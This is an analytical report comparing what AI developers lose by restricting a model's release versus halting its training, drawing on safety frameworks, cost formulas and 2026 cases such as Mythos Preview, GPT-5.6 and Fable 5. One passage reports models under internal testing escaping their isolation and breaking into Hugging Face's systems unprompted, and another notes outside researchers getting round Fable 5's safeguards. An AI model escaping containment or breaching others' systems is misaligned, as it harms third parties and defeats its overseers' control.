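# Restricting AI deployment or halting AI development: what each costs a developer and how far each can be believed

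## What it means to restrict a model's release and to halt its development

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. A company that finds such an ability, or finds that a model behaves in ways nobody intended, can respond in two broad ways. It can impose a deployment restriction, which limits who outside the company may use the model, or a development halt, which stops some or all training of that model or its successors. Many developers have published a safety framework, a policy that states which dangers the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them, including when it would restrict deployment or halt development.

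Developers often use the two responses together. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had "critical" hacking abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company planned more testing before any release and slowed Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. These are separate decisions that take effect at different points in a model's life.

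### From pretraining to release

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a model. The developer feeds a vast body of text and other data through a neural network and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until the network predicts the data well. This can take thousands of specialised chips and last for months. During pretraining, the model only makes predictions and takes no actions, so it has few ways to do harm.

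Reinforcement learning (RL) comes later. The model tries tasks, a grading system scores the attempts, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Many of the tasks involve running code or using software tools, so the model is already acting on real computers during RL. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) counts RL runs on the company's frontier models (its most capable ones) among its highest-risk work, because such runs can give a very able model access to sensitive systems and networks.

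Next comes internal deployment, when employees start to use the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats this as a separate stage between research and external deployment. According to a summary on a Japanese news site, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI keeps its models in environments cut off from the internet during research and relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Once staff use a model for daily work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure, which OpenAI regards as a large change in risk. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next. If the evidence is insufficient, the company may stop the training or withhold the release.

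Release is the last step, when customers get access to the model through an app or a programming interface. Some of them will deliberately try to make it do harm. A few developers also publish the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run the model.

A deployment restriction affects only this last step. Pretraining, RL and internal deployment can all continue, and the company's researchers can use the restricted model to help build the next one. A development halt stops pretraining or RL, but on its own it leaves customers with everything the company has already released. Neither response automatically ends internal deployment, because staff can keep using a model that the company refuses to sell or has stopped training.

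A large developer also has several models at different stages at once. While one is on sale, its successor may be in RL and a third may be in pretraining. An announcement that development has stopped therefore means little until the company says which work it has stopped.

### Degrees of restriction and halt

Both responses come in degrees, and the mildest form of either is a long way from the most severe.

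| Response | What stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Release to selected partners only | General public access | Use by chosen customers or testers, internal deployment, all training |
| Staged release | Immediate access for everyone | Access that widens group by group, internal deployment, all training |
| No release | All outside use of the model | Internal deployment, all training |
| Withdrawal | Outside use that had already begun | Internal deployment, all training |
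| Halt to one training run | Work on that run | Every other run, sales of released models |
| Halt to all RL | The later stage of training, for every model | Pretraining, internal deployment, sales |
| Delayed pretraining start | The first stage of the next model | RL on existing models, internal deployment, sales |
| Halt to all frontier work | All training of the most capable models | Sales of released models, work on smaller models |

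Restrictions can be finer than those in these rows, because a developer can release a model and hold back one of its abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) set out a plan to make the Astra model widely available but give its most advanced cybersecurity functions first to a small group of testers and then to defenders through an access programme, Daybreak Blue.

A narrow release, such as one limited to partners, may be a safety measure, a normal step in a launch, or both. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* includes "controlled deployment", in which a fixed percentage of users gets a new model before everyone else, and gives ordinary product testing as an example. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows the company to skip its full assessment of dangerous capabilities when it judges a trial with a few trusted testers to be low-risk.

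A developer can also halt some of its development while continuing the rest. In August 2026, OpenAI had finished a two-week pause in RL on its latest models intended for deployment. It was still holding back its largest planned RL run but continuing with smaller ones, so "pause" accurately described only part of its work.

### Misuse and misalignment

Misuse is harm done by people who use a model for dangerous ends. Misalignment is a model pursuing aims or taking actions that its developer did not intend. Restricting release is the natural answer to misuse. As long as outsiders cannot reach a model, and nobody steals its weights, they cannot use it to attack a power grid, and the company can go on training it. Misalignment may call for a halt, because a misaligned model can do damage during an RL run or while employees are working with it, and limiting customer access does not reduce that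 danger. Meta expects cyber and biological catastrophes to come mostly from hostile use of released models, but considers loss of control over a model about as likely in internal deployment as in any other kind. One case of harm before release occurred in July 2026, when models under internal testing at OpenAI, with some safeguards deliberately reduced for the test, got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had instructed them to target it, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, observed in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks are now emerging earlier, "during AI development itself".

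### What the current frameworks provide

OpenAI, Google and Meta do not divide the two responses this way in their own frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version of 15 April 2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that call for a set response. A model at "High" would significantly worsen an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, but it may continue to train it under appropriate security. A model at "Critical" would create a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI also requires safeguards while such a model is being developed, whether or not it plans a release.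 It is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet the Critical standard.

That instruction is the same in all three areas. OpenAI would have to stop work on a model that could help an expert design a new pathogen, which is a misuse risk, just as it would on a model that could run AI research without people. This is probably because withholding a model from customers does not protect it from thieves or rogue employees. OpenAI writes that its approach to Critical models must hold up against malicious people inside and outside the company as well as against misalignment. OpenAI must also have safeguards against misalignment in place before large-scale internal deployment of a model rated High for cybersecurity, a requirement that is neither a restriction nor a halt.

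OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met these conditions. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the result. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must then acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it adds no meaningful risk overall, and stay more protective than the rival.

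This text is due for replacement. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the existing document mostly dates back to 2023. No rewritten version appears to have come out by early December, though parts of the new approach have appeared in blog posts. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run, and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice. In the 2025 text, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it gave Astra that rating on 1 September 2026, under the old version.

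Google, the parent of Google DeepMind, published its current framework on 17 April 2026. Its rules are mostly about deployment. When a model reaches a threshold for misuse, Google must reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level before deploying the model externally. This duty expressly excludes internal deployment and further development. For misalignment, and for models that could greatly speed up AI research, Google extends the duty to "high-risk internal deployment", because a misaligned model can do harm through internal use, but not to further development.

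Google's only condition for continuing to train a model is security. It accepts further development if it has protected the weights to a recommended level or judges the existing protection adequate for other reasons. Its rules on acceptable risk don't require it to stop a training run over misalignment. On a plain reading, Google could find a model too risky for its own staff to use on sensitive work and still keep training it. A developer can therefore take misalignment seriously and write rules for it without promising to halt development.

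Meta's framework, now in its second version, is closer to OpenAI's and applies the same thresholds to misuse and to loss of control. At the "high" threshold, Meta will deploy a model only with safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". At "critical", it also restricts development, which will proceed only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". A later passage is stricter. It allows further development only once risk assessments are complete and Meta has validated that its safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

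Meta also gives a practical reason why the danger of releasing a model can lead it to halt development. If a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack and no safeguard would make it fit to deploy, Meta would have to prevent misuse by limiting access to the weights so tightly that a development team could no longer work on the model.

In the previous version of its framework, Meta wrote more directly that "we will stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and the company could not mitigate the risk. The new wording forbids much the same conduct, since it allows Meta to continue only under certain conditions and Meta must stop if they aren't met. But it is no longer a plain promise to stop, and the phrase "acceptable levels" gives Meta more room to conclude that the condition for continuing is met.

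METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, surveyed twelve companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found conditions for halting deployment in nine frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Six companies had both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. Amazon, Naver and xAI had only deployment conditions, Magic and NVIDIA had only development conditions, and Cohere had neither. A company's commitment to hold back a release is therefore no evidence that it has also committed to stop training. METR's counts date from December 2025, so they predate Google's and Meta's current frameworks and include a pledge to pause that Anthropic has since dropped.

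### The claim in three parts

How the two responses compare depends on how severe each one is. A two-week stop to one training run may well hurt a developer less than a year without releasing its best model. When the two are similarly severe, though, people often claim that a restriction hurts the developer less and is easier to believe, for three reasons. First, the company gives up some sales but continues training, which protects its lead, meaning the time a rival would need to reach its present level of capability. Second, a restriction is easier to undo, because the model already exists and the company only has to open access to it, whereas after a halt it still has to finish the training run. Third, a restriction is easier to check, because anyone can find out whether a model is on sale, while very few people outside a company can tell what its data centres are computing.

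## What a developer gives up by restricting release

A company that withholds a model loses less than the model would have earned. Some customers will buy one of its older models instead, approved partners may pay for access, and the company can use the chips that would have served the public for other work. The restriction costs the company the model's forgone earnings minus these offsets, plus some losses that take longer to appear.

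### Working out the cost

The revenue a company loses by restricting a model is what it could expect from releasing the model to everyone, minus what those customers will spend on its other models instead and what approved partners will pay for access.

The company also needs fewer chips to serve customers, but this may not save it money, because large developers lease computing capacity well in advance. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) reported in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed $417 billion in future compute and infrastructure leases when it filed for its stock-market listing in October. A developer owes rent on such leases whether or not it sells a particular model. Restricting a model does free chips to serve customers of other models, train the next model or run experiments.

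The direct cost is then:

net cost = R × (1 − c × v)

Here R is the lost revenue, c is the share of revenue spent on computing capacity to serve customers, and v is what a dollar's worth of freed capacity brings in when put to its next-best use. The value of v is 0 if the chips sit idle, 1 if the other work is worth exactly what the capacity costs, and above 1 if the company has too few chips for all the good uses it has for them.

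The following example is purely illustrative. A developer expects a new model to bring in $1 billion a month. If it restricts the model, customers will spend half of that on its older models instead, and approved partners will pay $50 million, so R is $450 million. Computing takes half of revenue for every model, which makes c 0.5, and the freed capacity is worth what it costs. The restriction costs $225 million a month. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

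| Assumption | Net cost per month |
|---|---|
| As above | $225 million |
| Freed capacity sits idle | $450 million |
| Freed capacity brings in twice what it costs | $0 |
| Only 20% of the spending moves to older models | $375 million |
| 80% of the spending moves to older models | $75 million |
| Partners pay nothing | $250 million |
| Partners pay $100 million | $200 million |

The result depends most on how much the company can earn from the freed capacity. When that capacity brings in twice what it costs, other customers are waiting who would pay as much for the same chips, so the company loses nothing by turning away users of the new model. Whether a good older model is available has the next largest effect. Partner revenue hardly matters in this example, though it would if the partners included most of the company's largest customers.

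### Slower losses, and what the company keeps

Some customers will leave for a rival and stay there after the restriction ends. If customers who together spend $100 million a month stay away for a year, the developer loses another $600 million on the original assumptions, almost as much as the $675 million direct cost of a three-month restriction. How many leave depends on what rivals are selling at the time.

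A developer also learns less from a model that few people use. OpenAI wanted to learn from the limited preview of its GPT-5.6 models whether its safeguards interfered with legitimate work, but a small group of partners will run into fewer such problems than the public would. Flaws in the safeguards can also go unnoticed when few people use the model. Before Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, its own staff, two governments and several outside organisations spent thousands of hours trying to get past the safeguards. Researchers at Amazon still found a new way round them, and according to Fortune (2026) they did so once the model was publicly available.

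Lower sales can also leave less money for the next model. OpenAI describes its business as a cycle in which broad access brings in revenue, revenue pays for computing capacity and research, and these produce better models for more people. A restriction slows that cycle, but a rich company can cover the lost revenue from savings for some time. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the listing documents, calculated that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. A restriction that costs a few hundred million dollars a month would not force a company in that position to train a smaller model, though it might force a start-up with a year's cash to do so.

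A developer that restricts release still has the trained model, which may speed up its research. It can also sell the model later, once it has better safeguards or once rivals' models have made the dangerous ability common. How much it earns then depends on how far rivals have caught up.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model it had publicly judged too risky for general release. The company was worried about the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. It instead gave defenders access through a programme described in its *Claude Project Glasswing*. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over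 fifteen countries.

Anthropic charged these users $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes). But it also promised them up to $100 million in free usage, enough for 800 billion output tokens. Partners would bring in little or no revenue until they had used up their credits, so it is safest to assume that partner revenue is about zero for the first months of a restriction like this one.

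Anthropic's business nevertheless grew very quickly while Mythos Preview was not on general sale. Its annualised revenue, a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year, was about $9 billion at the end of 2025. It had reached $47 billion by May and $65 billion by July, according to a Financial Times story that Willison (2026) summarised. The May figure predates any public release of a Mythos-class model, so customers must have been buying a lot of the older models. This fits the low-cost end of the example, where most spending moves to other products. The figures don't show how much faster Anthropic would have grown with Mythos on sale. They are also imprecise, since Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* points out that Anthropic seems to count some sales through cloud companies in full, where its peers count only their own share.

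The restriction may even have helped Anthropic. In *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, Nolan (2026) thought it was an unusual choice for a company preparing to list its shares, but one that "could pay off in the long run". Calling a model too capable to sell also advertises it, in this case to an audience that included some of the world's largest software buyers.

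Anthropic had kept the option to release later and used it on 9 June, less than three months after the announcement, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). It launched two products built on the same model. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and passed some requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners.

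To prepare a version for the public, Anthropic also had to move staff from other teams, doubling the number of people working on safeguards in the month before launch. It set the filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, and it began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. Anthropic admitted that the data rule "carries real costs for us with customers". Mowshowitz lists the rule, unpopular Opus models and strong competition from OpenAI's Astra as likely reasons that Anthropic's growth slowed to 45% over the three months of the third quarter. A developer that ends a restriction by adding safeguards may therefore keep losing some sales after the release.

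### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had its GPT-5.6 models ready for launch when the White House's cyber and science offices asked it to hold them back. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release.

On 26 June OpenAI opened the models to around 20 government-approved companies. It had thought it might need to stagger the release but had not expected such tight limits, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to this kind of process becoming the norm but said that complying was the best way to reach a broad release within weeks. It sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions from the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. The administration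 then approved a wider release, and OpenAI began offering the models to the public on 9 July (Quartz, 2026).

We can roughly estimate what the thirteen-day delay cost OpenAI. Its annualised revenue rose 35% between the start of July and late August, to just over $40 billion, and the Financial Times credited GPT-5.6 with lifting the company's results. The increase was about $10 billion a year, or $28 million a day. If GPT-5.6 produced the whole increase and would have done so from its first day on sale, the delay cost OpenAI about $370 million in sales, less than 1% of a year's revenue at the August rate. The real loss was probably smaller, because customers take time to adopt new models and OpenAI could use the chips for other things in the meantime.

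OpenAI knew throughout that the delay would probably be short, and it had little choice but to accept it. Its compliance is therefore poor evidence of how much revenue it would give up voluntarily, or of what an open-ended restriction would cost.

The release of GPT-5.6 also shows how quickly a withheld model can lose its market. OpenAI priced Sol, the strongest version, at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, about a quarter or less of what Anthropic had charged for Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, a test of cyber ability, OpenAI found Sol competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as many output tokens. One benchmark doesn't establish that the two models are equal, but a customer who wanted Mythos Preview for cyber work in April had a much cheaper alternative by July.

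### The forced withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had to remove Fable 5 three days after it went on sale. On 12 June, the company received an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The government had learned of the Amazon researchers' way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaw was minor and that other public models could do the same things. But it cut off everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality as they logged in.

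The directive also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. It therefore limited internal deployment, which a developer's own restriction normally leaves alone.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government approved access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after nineteen days.

The lost sales seem to have been modest. Ramp, which provides payment cards to businesses, publishes data on its customers' AI spending. In July, Fable 5 accounted for 8% of their spending on Anthropic's models and Opus 4.8 for 28%. If Fable also made up 8% of Anthropic's total revenue, it would have brought in about $14 million a day at the July rate, or $270 million over nineteen days. Anthropic kept some of that money. Opus's output tokens cost $25 per million, half of Fable's $50, so if all of Fable's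 customers had switched to Opus and used the same number of tokens, the loss would have been roughly $135 million. This estimate is crude, because Ramp's data leaves out consumers and July demand may differ from demand at launch.

FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by comparing forecasts from before and after the ban. Its central forecast for Anthropic's annualised revenue in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion. The forecast for Claude Code, the company's coding product, rose slightly because the product ran on Opus and Sonnet models that the ban did not cover.

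The larger effect was on the risk to investors. FutureSearch cut its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would list its shares by late May 2027 from about 88% to 78%. It also lowered the bottom of its range for the company's value 90 days after listing from $750 billion to $627 billion, then raised it to about $720 billion when the government lifted the order. Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, without the feared delay. But FutureSearch expected investors to remember that the government could switch off the company's best product within hours.

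Fortune suggested that foreign buyers might gradually move to domestic products, and that OpenAI might hesitate over its next release for fear that a similar order would cost it billions of dollars. Some customers had to make new plans at short notice, and Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) told readers they had until 20 June to claim a refund.

Anthropic also made concessions to get the model back on sale, and these continued after its return. It trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. It promised government testers earlier access to important new models, help from its technical staff, and a "significant" share of computing capacity for government testing and research.

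Withdrawing a model costs a developer more than never releasing it, even when the lost sales are the same, because withdrawal also brings refunds and breaks whatever customers have built on the model. The difference was probably unusually small in the June case, since few businesses can have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days. Removing a model that had run inside customers' software for a year would disrupt them far more.

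### When chips are scarce

In one row of the worked example, restricting release costs the developer nothing, because it is so short of chips that it can fill the freed capacity with equally profitable customers. A company in this position could hold back a model for commercial reasons and claim it was being cautious.

People almost immediately accused Anthropic of restricting Mythos Preview because it lacked computing capacity, rather than for safety. Adepu's *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns* reports that OpenAI told investors Anthropic didn't have enough capacity for the model. OpenAI is a rival with an interest in that explanation, but Anthropic had written something similar in a leaked draft announcement. In the draft, quoted in WaveSpeedAI's *What Is Claude Mythos?*, Anthropic called the model "very expensive to serve" and said it was working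 to make it much more efficient before any general release. It also planned to start with a small group of customers who would assess the model's uses in cybersecurity, so it had both reasons in mind. Lee's (2026) *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* reports that the suspicion had grown by May, partly because Anthropic's existing services had become unreliable. Anthropic has said that it restricted Mythos purely for safety.

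Shortages of this kind do happen. In September 2026 OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, saying openly that it needed to protect capacity for existing subscribers who were using its Astra models. The cheaper plans and the API stayed open. But the freeze came in the same week that chief executive Sam Altman told staff the company might slow its development for safety, and Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported the two together as a "double-pause". If OpenAI had also withheld a model for safety that month, it could have used the freed chips to serve the people it was turning away, so the restriction would have cost it very little.

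Even when a company gives up little by restricting a model's release, the restriction protects the public from misuse while it lasts, whatever the company's motive. But the motive affects when the restriction ends. A company that is waiting for chips rather than safeguards will release the model when the chips arrive, which may be before the safeguards are ready.

Who receives access gives outsiders some idea of why a developer restricted release. A company that is short of chips can raise its prices, cap usage or start a waiting list, and it has little reason to turn away a customer who will pay the full price. Anthropic chose organisations that defend important software and gave them $100 million of free usage. This is only modest evidence of caution, since that sum was about 0.2% of its annualised revenue in May and many of the partners were already valuable customers.

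Anthropic's conduct since June is much better evidence. The company sells Fable to the public and limits Mythos to vetted users, although both are the same underlying model. A shortage of chips cannot explain this, because a customer who switched between them would use roughly the same capacity. Anthropic has also kept the restriction after large price cuts. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost, and Anthropic still provides Mythos 5.2 only to vetted cyber defenders and life scientists.

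Nobody outside Anthropic can tell the two explanations apart for the spring of 2026, before Fable existed. Mythos Preview's limited release is therefore weak evidence that the company would give up revenue for safety, even if safety was its real reason. Later restrictions may be easier to judge. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed to about $800 billion of computing capacity, though he expects it to need more. If supply catches up with demand, the chips freed by withholding a model will be worth less, so withholding it will cost more.

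## What a developer gives up by halting training

A developer that halts training can keep selling the models it has already released, so it loses no revenue at first. Later, it pays for chips and staff that it can't use as planned, and its next model reaches customers late. If its models also help build their successors, its research falls behind too, and the resulting gap in capability can keep widening after training resumes.

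### Chips, staff and a later launch

A developer owes rent on its leased chips during a halt, just as it does during a restriction. How much of that money it wastes depends on what else it can use the chips for. If only pretraining stops, it can use them to run RL on existing models, test safety methods or serve customers. If all frontier training stops, a developer that already has enough chips to serve its customers will probably leave some chips idle.

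A developer that halts training can move staff to other work. When Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, it also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to projects such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. The company still gets useful work for their salaries, but it loses the capability work they would have done. That loss continues after the halt if they don't return to their old teams.

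The late launch can cost far more than idle chips. Suppose a one-month halt pushes the next model's release back by a month. Customers spend that month with the older model, exactly as they would if the company had finished the new one on time and withheld it, so the lost sales are the same. But a restriction holds up one model, while a halt may hold up every model after it. The direct cost of a halt is then:

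direct cost = D × [K × (1 − v) + n × G]

D is the length of the halt in months. K is the monthly cost of the chips and staff that would have been training the model, and v is again what a dollar's worth of those chips and staff brings in at their next-best use. G is the net monthly gain from having a new model on sale, and n is the number of later models delayed by the full length of the halt.

As an illustration, suppose K is $200 million, other work recovers 70% of that value, and G is $225 million, the monthly cost of withholding a new model in the earlier example. A one-month halt then wastes $60 million of capacity and loses $225 million for each model released a month late. The total is $285 million if the company catches up after one late model, and $735 million if the next three are all a month late.

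The launch may also be delayed by less than the length of the halt. Anthropic wanted the extra weeks mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. If it would otherwise have done some of that work between training and release, doing that part during the halt does not delay the launch.

### How a halt compounds

A better model speeds up the research that produces the next one, for example by writing the code for experiments so that researchers can test more ideas. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that an Anthropic researcher told METR that staff had once skipped some experiments because coding a single idea could take up to two days. With AI help, the researcher said, they were trying far more ideas.

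Suppose that a developer's speed of progress depends only on the capability it has already reached. Let C(t) be its capability at time t if it never halts. Now it stops all work for a period D. When it starts again, it has the same capability as before the halt and therefore the same speed, so it follows the path it would have followed anyway, but D later. Its capability at any later time is C(t − D), and the gap between that and what it would have had is:

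gap = C(t) − C(t − D) ≈ speed at time t × D

The approximation holds when D is short enough that the speed changes little during the halt. The developer stays D behind in time after it resumes work. The gap in capability stays constant if the developer's speed does, but doubles if the speed later doubles, even long after the halt has ended.

A developer that halts training gives up some growth in the length of tasks its models can complete. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. In its original results, the length frontier models could manage doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If a developer on that trend halted for six weeks, the longest tasks its models could complete would afterwards be about 21% shorter than they would have been. That is a loss of about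 two hours if the frontier is at ten-hour tasks, or 21 hours if it is at 100-hour tasks.

The proportional gap, though, stays at 21 percent throughout. It would grow only if the doubling time got shorter.

The assumption behind the derivation is also too strict, because progress depends on chips and new staff as well as on the models a company already has. Chips and staff may keep arriving during a halt. A developer that receives more chips during a halt can progress faster once training resumes than it would have at the same capability without the halt, so it may end up less than D behind.

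### METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace

The best public evidence on how much progress has sped up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. At that pace, losing six weeks of work means giving up about as much progress as losing twelve weeks did before.

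METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They did not try the unreleased models.

Their main public measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* notes that Epoch AI, the research group that created the original index, thinks a faster trend had already begun in early 2024. METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, so the doubling is in addition to that earlier acceleration.

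METR's various figures give quite different answers for a six-week halt:

| Basis | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | Old-pace weeks of progress lost in a six-week halt |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times | 12 |
| Range that would not have surprised METR | 1.3 to 3 times | 8 to 18 |
| Index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | 11 (9 to 17) |
| Index, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times | 7 to 17 |
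| Index, with all developers' models included | 1.4 times | 8 |

METR offered two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would exaggerate the later jump, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

The team was not unanimous, and outsiders cannot fully check its reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. However, Anthropic's own staff had reached a similar figure in August. According to Brinsa, they told the public that AI was not yet doubling the speed of the company's research, but the central estimate in their private report was just below a doubling. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*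 (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

A faster pace does not by itself show that the loss from a halt compounds, because Anthropic might have made a single jump and then returned to its old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could fit that reading, with Mythos as the jump, but argues that the unreleased models rule it out. The cause of the acceleration also matters. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it.

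On this guess, if the pace of progress has doubled, AI supplies about 80% of the increase, or 40% of all current progress. Researchers keep that help during a halt to pretraining because they can still use their existing models, though they have to wait longer for better ones. The figure of twelve weeks for six therefore applies to a halt that stops all research, and Anthropic's delay of one pretraining run should set the company back less.

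How much less depends on how much research can continue without a large training run. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, attributes progress to more training compute and to better methods, which get more out of each unit of compute. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates that methods would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress without faster growth in compute. By that estimate, methods now account for 75% to 83% of progress. A company that delays a training run but keeps working on methods can start the delayed run with better ones. It will keep less than that full share of progress, because some ideas can only be proven in large runs.

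Cotra also explains why researchers' sense of their own speed is a poor guide to the company's pace. Progress depends on chips for experiments as well as on ideas, and good ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Doubling overall progress might therefore require speeding up the researchers about tenfold. In informal polls, Anthropic staff put their own speed-up at about twelvefold. Losing access to the newest models would drastically slow their daily work but have far less effect on the company's overall progress.

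Compounding may not continue at this strength. METR's estimate mostly concerns tasks that a program can grade. In separate tests, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, Newsroom America reported. If people still have to choose what to research, each better model will speed up its successor by less than the benchmark scores imply. However, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious shortage of computing power or data that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

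### Repeated waits

A company can also slow this cycle without stopping training by waiting before it uses each new model in research. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has adopted an experimental 14-day wait of this kind for models that advance the frontier. The wait limits only internal deployment, so the company could still sell the model in the meantime.

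In a simulation by Gould and Bostock (2026), repeated waits delayed superintelligence surprisingly little. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, they used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 14-day wait after every new model delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days, in each case less than three times the length of a single wait. The delays were short because researchers could keep working with the previous model, which was only slightly worse.

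These results depend heavily on the forecasting model, but they support treating the loss of the next model for a few weeks as different from stopping research altogether. Under the simple derivation, a single 60-day stop to all work would put the developer 60 days behind. That is almost half the delay from applying a 60-day wait to every model on the way to superintelligence.

### How large the leads are

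A six-week delay may not hurt a developer much in itself, but falling behind a rival will. If a developer leads a rival by time L and halts for time D while the rival keeps the same pace, its lead shrinks to L − D. The rival moves ahead once D exceeds L.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called his company's six-week delay "very substantial" because leads in AI are short. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks would use up about half of a three-month lead, but only an eighth to a quarter of the lead over Chinese models. A two-week halt would use up about 15% of a three-month lead, while a six-month halt would erase that lead and put the company three months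 behind.

The Epoch index suggests that the gap with China is at the short end of Amodei's range. In a comment on *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026), another user pointed out that the American model GPT-5.5 Pro had passed the score of China's Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 April, six months before Kimi came out.

That comparison leaves out models that companies use internally but have not released. If the closed developers have much stronger unreleased models, their lead in research is longer than their lead in products. A company could then halt training for some time before it affected what customers can buy, because it would still have new models to release.

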